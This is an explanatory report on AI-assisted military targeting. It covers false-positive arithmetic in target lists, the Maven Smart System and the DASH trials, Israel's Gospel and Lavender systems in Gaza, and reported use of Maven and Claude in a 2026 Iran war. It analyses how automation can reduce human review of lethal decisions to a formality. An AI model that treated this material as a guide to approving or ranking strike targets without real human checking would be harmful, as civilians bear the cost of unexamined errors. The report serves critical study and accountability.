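A strike rarely shows whether the target was correctly identified. Wreckage can show that a vehicle was a launcher, but a body often gives no evidence of whether the person belonged to an armed group. If the force then records the dead man as a fighter because he was on the target list, any mistake enters the data as a correct identification, and the next model may learn from it.

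### Thresholds and base rates

Even a model with a low error rate can produce a list that includes many civilians. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people live in an area and 20,000 of them are fighters. A model gives everyone a score, and the force lists everyone above a threshold. With a loose threshold, the model finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. A stricter threshold lowers those figures to 60 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

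| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Civilians on the list | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 35% | 8% |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the 980,000 civilians puts 9,800 of them on the list. The model's overall accuracy obscures this error, because even a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate. At the looser threshold, the model classifies 98.8 per cent of the population correctly, yet more than a third of the people on its list are civilians.

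The stricter threshold gives a list with far fewer civilians but misses 8,000 fighters. If the force runs through that list and a commander asks for more names, moving to the looser threshold adds 6,000 fighters and 8,820 civilians, so about 60 per cent of the *new* names are wrong. The share for the whole list is only 35 per cent because it includes the earlier, more accurate names. A force that lowers its threshold whenever it runs short of targets will get a higher proportion of civilians in each new batch.

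The results also depend on the base rate, which is the share of fighters in the population. If the force uses the same model in an area with only 2,000 fighters among a million people, the model lists 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians at the looser threshold, so about 85 per cent of the people on the list are civilians.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose analysts review the first list of 27,800 names, keep 90 per cent of the fighters and remove 90 per cent of the civilians. That leaves 16,200 fighters and 980 civilians, so civilians make up about 6 per cent of the new list. But analysts can only do this if they have evidence that the model did not use, or can notice something in the data that it missed. If they look at the same phone records and ask whether the score seems reasonable, they will probably approve most of the same mistakes.

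In a real war, nobody could fill in this table with confidence. The force would not know how many fighters there were, and without ground truth it could not measure how many civilians the model had flagged.

### Old records and wrong coordinates

A target can score high even when the information behind it is wrong. Suppose the enemy moved its rockets out of the warehouse last week and forty displaced families moved in. The detector correctly identifies the building as a warehouse, the coordinates are exact, and three older reports place rockets inside. The score may be very high because it depends on how well the target fits the records, which are out of date. If several databases have copied the same old entry, the mistake will look like a well-supported finding.

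A US strike in 2026 hit an Iranian girls' school that had once been part of a naval base. In 1999, without any AI involvement, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and later said that the embassy had moved and US maps were wrong. Manson told The Verge that one map did show the new location, and that someone worried about the target tried to phone in a warning but could not reach anyone in time.

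Information can be wrong even when it is only seconds old. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 case in Afghanistan in which the battery ran out in a device that US troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A targeting program would have received valid coordinates and could have matched them to the nearest aircraft without any problem.

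Connected databases might have prevented the embassy bombing, because software can quickly compare every map and flag discrepancies. But they could also speed up the selection of targets from the outdated map. The outcome depends on whether someone has programmed the comparison and whether the software withholds the target until a person resolves the discrepancy.

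## How does AI change the work of the people who approve strikes?

Software such as the Maven Smart System reduces the number of people who handle a target before an officer approves it. Much of the work it removes is copying and moving data, but some of the people who did that work also looked at the data and could object if it seemed wrong.

### From nine systems to one screen

In the older workflow, an analyst who suspected a warehouse held rockets might watch drone video on one system, read intercepts on a second and check a map on a third. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a presentation quoted by CSIS that getting from a detection to a strike used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving the detections between them. That helps explain why Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, thought analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data.

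*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US air planners have kept target lists in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Secrecy rules and poor connections often forced different commands to edit separate copies. One command could move a warehouse to the no-strike list because families were sheltering there, while a planner elsewhere kept working from an old spreadsheet that still listed it as a target.

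With Maven, an officer can do everything on one screen, from selecting a target to watching the strike. If the officer chooses artillery, the software sends the approved target and the order to the artillery's computer system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates and risk getting a digit wrong, which could move the strike by hundreds of metres.

Officers who approve strikes used to wait while their staff built a case, and could then question the people who had built it. Now they may face a queue of cases that software has put together. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. Experiments on over-reliance give a better idea of how common such behaviour is than one soldier's experience.

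### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure on Maven's effect on staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. According to the Pentagon, the first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters in 2020, and they now take place three times a year. Soldiers practise the whole kill chain, first in simulations and finally by firing live rounds at practice targets.

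Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a US cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell was backed by more than 2,000 staff and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

This comparison covers output and staffing. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell, and the general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient the targeting was. The conditions also differed, because the Iraq cell was fighting a real enemy who could hide among civilians. The headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The count of 20 probably excludes these engineers and the people who labelled the training images.

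Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has improved since then, and a team can work quickly even with a tool that makes that many mistakes if its members are good at discarding them. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling.

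### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested planning tools more directly in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second trial, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for targets already identified. Seven teams of developers, six of them from companies, watched the crews work without AI and then built tools to help them. The final round compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

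*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews, with about the same accuracy. Two of the developers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, far more than a crew could read. The software would have to hide most of them, so its ranking would largely determine which options the crew considered.

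In the third trial, that September, American, Canadian and British staff had to produce complete plans for problems such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

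Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand. The company with the best tool had reformatted all that material for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. Experienced staff with familiar problems and data would probably score well above 48 per cent, but would still be much slower than the machines.

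Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (outputs the software makes up) in the third trial, but TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports them in other Air Force tests.

The published results don't report how often people caught a bad recommendation, which is what matters most for approval. In one case in the second trial, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, so a crew that received ten would have to spot about three bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. That works well if the user has the time and knowledge to fix the rest. "Valid" here means that a plan made tactical sense, not that anyone had checked whether the warehouse really held rockets.

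### Three forms of approval

An officer may examine each target afresh, approve a whole list at once, or approve a category of targets in advance. AI affects each kind of approval differently.

Officers often have to examine dynamic targets, such as a launcher on a road, from scratch. Software can help find and identify the target and choose a weapon faster, which puts more pressure on the officer to hurry the review.

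For planned air strikes, a commander usually approves a list of targets. The US planning cycle often handles hundreds of targets at a time, and staff lock the list 36 hours before the day's strikes begin. The strikes are spread over 24 hours, so the last aircraft may attack from a list that is 60 hours old. Pilots and their headquarters can still call off a strike, but only if they learn that something has changed.

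Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could make the list much easier to change. Today, adding one late target can mean finding another aircraft, crew and tanker, and adjusting all the missions that were going to use them. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated by having to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become priorities. Software could work through the changes in minutes. A planner who learned about the families could then quickly replace the warehouse, but could also add a target just as fast, after fewer people had examined it.

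Commanders can also approve a category of targets before anyone has found a particular one. In Bateman and Manson, Manson describes an argument she heard that, in a possible war in the Pacific, US forces might treat everything in a certain area of sea as hostile once civilian ships had had time to leave. An algorithm would then only need to detect a vessel, not identify it. A fishing boat that could not leave because its engine had broken would also fit the category.

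If an officer still has to approve each attack under such a rule, they may only be checking whether the vessel is inside the area. The more important judgement, that no civilians remain there, was made earlier, probably by someone else.

### Decisions made before the target appears

The same shift happens in less extreme cases. Whoever sets a detector's threshold decides how many doubtful objects reach the approving officer. Whoever maintains the no-strike list determines whether a warning about the school appears on the screen. In the second DASH trial, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. A developer who makes that adjustment improves all later recommendations, instead of rejecting bad ones one at a time as the approving officer does.

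Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users of these systems can also redesign the workflow so that steps happen one after another or at the same time. A staff officer could require a lawyer to clear the warehouse before anyone assigns an aircraft. Another could have both happen at once, which would be faster, but the lawyer would then be reviewing a strike that colleagues were already preparing.

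Commanders and politicians also decide in advance how much civilian harm they will accept. Armed forces are bringing AI into this decision too, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force has 1,000 possible targets. Analysts expect 150 of the strikes to kill at least one civilian, and 20 of those to kill more than ten. If every strike expected to kill more than zero civilians must go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, they receive 150 cases. If the threshold is ten, they receive only 20, and less senior officers decide the other 130. Software that estimates casualties can sort these cases in seconds, but someone has to choose the threshold. That person affects how closely anyone will look at those 130 strikes, but may never see any of them.

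Making such decisions early lets staff test a threshold or argue about a rule in peacetime, with lawyers present and no aircraft waiting. But a mistake could then apply to many targets before anyone notices it. The officer who approves the strike may not know who set the threshold, or why, and may have no power to change it.

### How much time does each target get?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One officer approving 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have had 14.4 minutes for each.

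That time shrinks if the review is stricter. If every target needed separate reviews by two of the ten officers, each review could last only 7.2 minutes. If the officers also rejected half of the proposals, they would have to review 2,000 to approve 1,000, leaving 3.6 minutes per review.

None of these figures records how long anyone spent on a target. Armed forces identify and plan many targets long before they attack them, and Manson suggests that the Iranian targets included some the US had already chosen and others it found during the war. Suppose officers had thoroughly reviewed 900 of the 1,000 targets before the war. If the ten officers spent all 24 hours on the other 100, they would have 144 minutes for each. The 900 older targets would still need a check for recent changes, which might be quick for an isolated radar station but not for a warehouse in a town.

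If a careful review takes 30 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Finishing in a day would require 42 people working 12-hour shifts and doing nothing else. A cell of 20 would need more staff, fewer new targets or a shorter review, however good its software was.

### More time to think, or fewer people checking?

Supporters of these systems argue that automation leaves people more time for judgement. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third DASH trial, said that AI could free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. This is plausible for much of the work that Maven replaces, since an analyst who no longer has to carry printouts between terminals can spend longer examining a possible target.

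But a force does not have to use the time that way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that staff who use software to plan artillery resupply could spend the time they save either responding faster or reviewing their plans for longer. A commander who believes that the side with the faster OODA loop wins has a strong reason to choose speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders may respond to good software by cutting staff and time further, and that staff may stop checking information because they assume the system has already checked it. If the system failed, a much smaller staff would have trouble doing the work by hand.

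Critics expect the loss of checks to matter more. Just Security, a law and policy site, warns that AI shortens the time for human review, and that oversight could become a formality if operators lose the expertise and confidence to question the system's outputs. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on the issue in September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

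The effect of removing people from the approval process depends on what they were doing. Removing a clerk who only retypes coordinates would not weaken review, but removing a reviewer could let more wrong targets through. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong targets and makes mistakes independently of the others. Of 100 wrong targets, on average 20 would get past one reviewer, four past two, and 0.8 past three. Cutting from three reviewers to one would therefore let through 25 times as many wrong targets. But reviewers who all look at the same summary are not independent, so the second and third add little.

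Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the same staff. To find out which effect is larger, a force would need to record how long officers spend on each case, whether they open the original images, and how often they reject a recommendation. Manson thinks the public needs to know more about this, including whether officers had enough time and whether they would doubt the machine or themselves first. Rejection rates are hard to interpret by themselves, because an officer who rejects almost nothing may be careless or may be getting good recommendations.

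A better test would be to plant known mistakes in an exercise. The organisers could give a traditional staff and a small team with AI the same 200 cases, including 20 that should be rejected, such as a strike on a warehouse now full of families. They could count how many of the 20 each team approved, then repeat the test with less time per case. If the small team approved fewer of them than the traditional staff with the same time per case, that would support the claim that automation helps judgement. If it did worse mainly when its members had to hurry, the force would know it was cutting review time too far.

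Exercises can't fully reproduce a war, so evidence about real strikes matters too. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced AI there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The investigation examined what happened to civilians, which neither Scarlet Dragon nor DASH could do. But the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time, so investigators would also need records of who checked each target and what they saw to tell whether weaker review caused the increase.

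## How did Israel use AI to choose targets in Gaza?

Israeli officers have described to reporters how the military checked targets in Gaza, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has published a detailed reply, but no public record shows who checked each target or how long they took. The dispute is mainly about two target-recommendation systems, Gospel and Lavender. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", is often confused with them but does a different job.

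### Buildings, people and locations

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to strike. Its algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of military use. In the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) reported that one algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a standing list of possible IDF targets.

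Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, according to Abraham (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a lecture by an Israeli intelligence officer and concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the model records of people whom the military already suspects of being militants, but no confirmed examples of civilians. The model finds traits that the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match those traits.

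Such traits reportedly include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, so a new address had become weak evidence that someone was a militant.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when a target enters a particular place, often the family home. It is not used to determine whether someone is a militant. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any further technical details.

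The errors of Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" can compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the people Lavender lists are militants and "Where's Daddy?" is right 80 per cent of the time about who is at home. If the two kinds of error are independent, 72 per cent of the strikes would be on a house with the intended militant inside.

### What the officers described

Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, along with Palestinian witnesses and official statements. The second, Abraham's, appeared in April 2024 and drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The intelligence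 sources in both investigations are anonymous.

The first investigation was mainly about Gospel. Sources said that in the 2014 and 2021 wars, the air force hit 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones within a few weeks. In 2023 the IDF struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, and still had more to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based centre produced 100 a day in 2021. One person who worked there said the staff had no time to study a target in depth and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

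Lavender became important when the IDF widened its targeting policy. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the IDF bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and an officer first had to establish the person's role, address and whereabouts. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. Commanders then made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who they were.

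Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that this was a peak and that the number changed depending on how broadly the IDF defined a Hamas operative.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the sources said, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong.

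The true number may have been higher. The sample came from the threshold in use at the time, but B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Names added at a lower threshold are more likely to be wrong, as with any such model. B. recalled that the system then began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. Another source had seen data on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the training set, which would lead the model to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

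For junior targets, the remaining check was whether the person was a man, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, and said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother or son. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

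Two sources said that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, up from an earlier limit of zero. B. remembered the limit falling to five after a week and then rising again. For strikes on some battalion and brigade commanders, the limit was more than 100. The officers said they usually bombed junior militants at home, using unguided bombs because the IDF did not want to spend expensive ones on them. Sometimes the militant was not in the house when the bomb hit.

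These accounts are not fully consistent about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Yet the blanket approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units or misremembered dates, and outsiders cannot check which.

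Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the IDF used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. So nobody outside the military can link a particular death to a Lavender score. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but +972 had shared them with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them.

Some sceptics took the claims more seriously as reporting continued. RUSI, a London defence think tank, published an early article saying the IDF was unlikely to have an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as press reports about Gospel implied. RUSI's later article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, acknowledged that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions and concluded that the IDF had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

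### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants (reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said the database was not a list of people forces could attack, and denied having any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said most of its munitions were precision-guided.

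The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account in an article last updated in October 2026. By this account, Gospel suggests which physical objects an analyst should research, and the analyst then independently examines the basis of each suggestion. Lavender organises existing intelligence about suspected militants. Neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander separately decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category.

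Part of the disagreement is about wording, since a database that links a man to known militants can be "merely a tool" and still determine whose file an analyst opens. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of the two accounts, finds them partly compatible because both describe software analyzing the data first. The accounts differ on whether anyone properly examined the result.

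The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In the 2023 lecture, the officer who headed AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, while people made the final decisions. The lecture does not show that this tool was Lavender, but three people familiar with Israel's systems later told Dwoskin that Lavender scores people this way.

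The IDF mostly describes its rules for human review, whereas the officers describe what they did. An army can require independent examination even if some units ignore the rule or commanders suspend it. The IDF could settle much of the argument by publishing how long analysts spent on each name in October 2023 and how many they rejected.

### Seconds, minutes or hours?

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously. They described an argument about quality that had started inside the military years before the war. An audit found that some programs for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Hamas members often used the word for "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from talk about the fruit. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.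 An analyst could click through to the evidence, but a former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which kind of source a finding came from.

The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, considered AI a "game-changer" for the pace of the work but not for its quality.

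Dwoskin found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, at least nine times as long as the 20 seconds B. described. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the IDF cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and one person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

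Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite Dwoskin's article in a footnote on this dispute in their study of automation bias, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

Their first point goes further than the evidence they cite. The range of three minutes to five hours shows that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere, but the same article supports the claim that some officers checked only the target's sex, which B. said took 20 seconds. B. also said that permission to bomb still depended on a separate assessment of civilian harm, so the 20 seconds covers only one step of the decision. Practice most likely varied between units and over time, and some junior targets probably got almost no review of whether they were militants.

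Their second point is well supported, and it holds even if B.'s account is entirely accurate. B. said officers skipped the evidence because their superiors had told them they could.

Lack of staff does not fully explain the short reviews either. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts on nothing but Lavender's 37,000 names, they could have spent half an hour on each and finished in just over five days. Spending five hours on each would have taken 51 days. The soldiers also had other work, including Gospel's proposals, so the reviews would have taken longer than this. But they could have spent several minutes on each person if commanders had accepted fewer strikes per day.

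### What the software added and what commanders chose

Commanders made every rank of Hamas's armed wing a target before they relied on Lavender to find the junior members. People also set the score at which a person became a target, how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, the evidence analysts needed and the type of bomb. They could have used the same phone tracker to strike militants away from home, but Abraham's sources said that the IDF preferred to strike homes because people were easiest to find there.

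In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, according to ThePrint's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Dawn reports that the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in one day. The IDF confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules but said it had followed the law, The Forward reports.

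Removing the daily limit mattered more because the software was producing so many targets, and a limit per strike does not cap the total number of deaths. At 15 civilians for each of 37,000 names, the rule would in theory have allowed 555,000 civilian deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The IDF came nowhere near that total. With the few dozen senior targets of earlier wars, the same rule would have allowed several hundred deaths.

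People chose the policy, but the software made it feasible, because officers could not have identified tens of thousands of junior militants by hand within weeks, or watched for each of them to come home. The software may also have made the strikes easier to approve. B., who said that the machine "did it coldly", trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

Much of the killing, however, can be explained without Lavender. Two weeks into the bombing, at about the time the lists reportedly got blanket approval, the counted dead already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. In the first five days, about half of the 2,687 targets were what the IDF calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that these strikes were meant to put pressure on Hamas by shocking civilians. One source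 had been told in earlier campaigns to look for towers where half a floor could be linked to Hamas. People had decided that half a floor was enough, though Gospel could speed up the search for such towers.

Software also affected the estimates of civilian harm. A soldier told Dwoskin that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided that estimate by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 4,000 people, an estimate of 900 still present would give 22.5 per cent and a green light, even for a building where 30 people were sheltering with phones that had run out of battery. The method also missed children without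 phones. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate, though much slower.

### American companies and later evidence

Unit 8200 considered hiring Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, but decided to build its own data-mining software, according to Dwoskin. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of products from two other American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, rose steeply after 7 October. This shows that commercial AI became part of Israel's war effort, but not that it picked the people on Lavender's lists. General-purpose tools can translate and search intercepted conversations, and a mistranslation could reach an analyst as evidence against someone.

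In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic calls and messages, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. That September, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

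More recent writing is about how to interpret the earlier disclosures. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), argue that Lavender violates the law of war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. One of Abraham's sources, D., made a similar point in 2024, saying that an official link between every target and Hamas "loses all meaning" when the policy is permissive enough.

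The IDF would answer that a commander assesses each strike individually, but that assessment depends on the information the commander has. A file with a name, a score, an address and an expected number of civilian deaths looks much the same whether an analyst spent five hours on it or 20 seconds.

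## What did AI-assisted targeting achieve in the Iran war of 2026?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, published a running count of the targets it struck but disclosed very little about how its staff chose and checked them. AI targeting software probably helped US forces find and strike targets faster, but the public record does not support the claim that it raised their tempo tenfold. The war was still going on nine months after the first attack.

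### Targets, strikes and bombs

CENTCOM initially reported 900 targets after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Later accounts put the first day at more than 1,000. CENTCOM reported about 6,000 targets in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and more than 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The count had passed 13,000 by 6 April, the date of CENTCOM's last *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

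| Time since the start | US targets struck so far | Rough daily average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 900 to 1,000 | 900 to 1,000 |
| 2 days | 1,200 | 200 to 300 |
| 3 days | 1,700 | 500 |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 days | 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 220 |

The averages are approximate because CENTCOM rounded its totals. They broadly agree with CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which found that after the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

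The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists "over 13,000 targets struck", which people often describe as 13,000 strikes. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains why the difference between targets and strikes matters. If two aircraft attack the same bunker on different nights and each drops two bombs, that counts as one target, two strikes and four munitions. There is no standard ratio for converting one count into another.

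Officials used "strikes" and "targets" interchangeably. The White House credits "more than 2,000 strikes" with shattering Iran's command structures, then lists more than 2,000 command and control targets. The categories it names add up to about 7,500 targets, leaving over 5,000 undescribed. A count of targets struck also does not show whether they were the right ones. The first day's attacks also hit a girls' school in Minab.

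### What is known about Maven and Claude

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House noted that he did not name the tools. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the Maven Smart System at a Palantir conference. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) treats his description as an account of Maven's use in the war, and reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. However, Stanley's quoted words describe what the software can do, not which Iranian targets it proposed.

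Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said on a podcast with Bateman that the system was "certainly part of" the campaign. It is much less clear how well it worked. Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). A crew that learns about a missile battery that quickly may be able to avoid it. The claim does not show how AI affected the choice of targets.

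The evidence about Anthropic's model Claude is thinner. The Washington Post reported in early March that, during planning for the war, "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In the passage quoted by Reece (2026), the newspaper attributes this to two unnamed people it had spoken to. The Decoder and Responsible Statecraft relied on the same story, so their reports do not confirm it. The Pentagon had not clarified how it used the model, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026).

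The Post's wording also doesn't make clear which part of the system did what. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had a language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude helps the other parts work together and does not recommend targets directly. This fits Manson's account of what language models add. Klare describes a larger role for the combined system, saying it can list targets by type, rank them, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

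These accounts are compatible if Claude mainly handles requests. An officer might ask for all missile batteries near the coast, and Claude would turn the question into a search of targets that other programs had already found. If Claude sorted or summarised the results, it would still influence which battery the officer looked at first.

Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 13,000 targets came from software, how many proposals officers rejected or how long they spent on each. The Post's "hundreds" is too vague to show Maven's share of even the first day's targets, since 300 suggestions would make up less than a third of them at most, while 900 could make up nearly all.

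### A tenfold gain over what?

CSIS's explainer on Maven calls the 1,000 targets of the first day "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system existed, but it doesn't give the baseline. The figure probably comes from the official's estimate, reported by Manson, that computer vision raised capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000. That capacity is the number of targets a staff can process, which is different from the number a force can strike.

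Making one step of targeting ten times faster can speed up the whole process by much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target takes ten hours to prepare and that analysts spend four of them finding and identifying it. If software makes that work ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 hours, which makes preparation about 1.6 times as fast. The force may still have to wait for an aircraft before it can strike.

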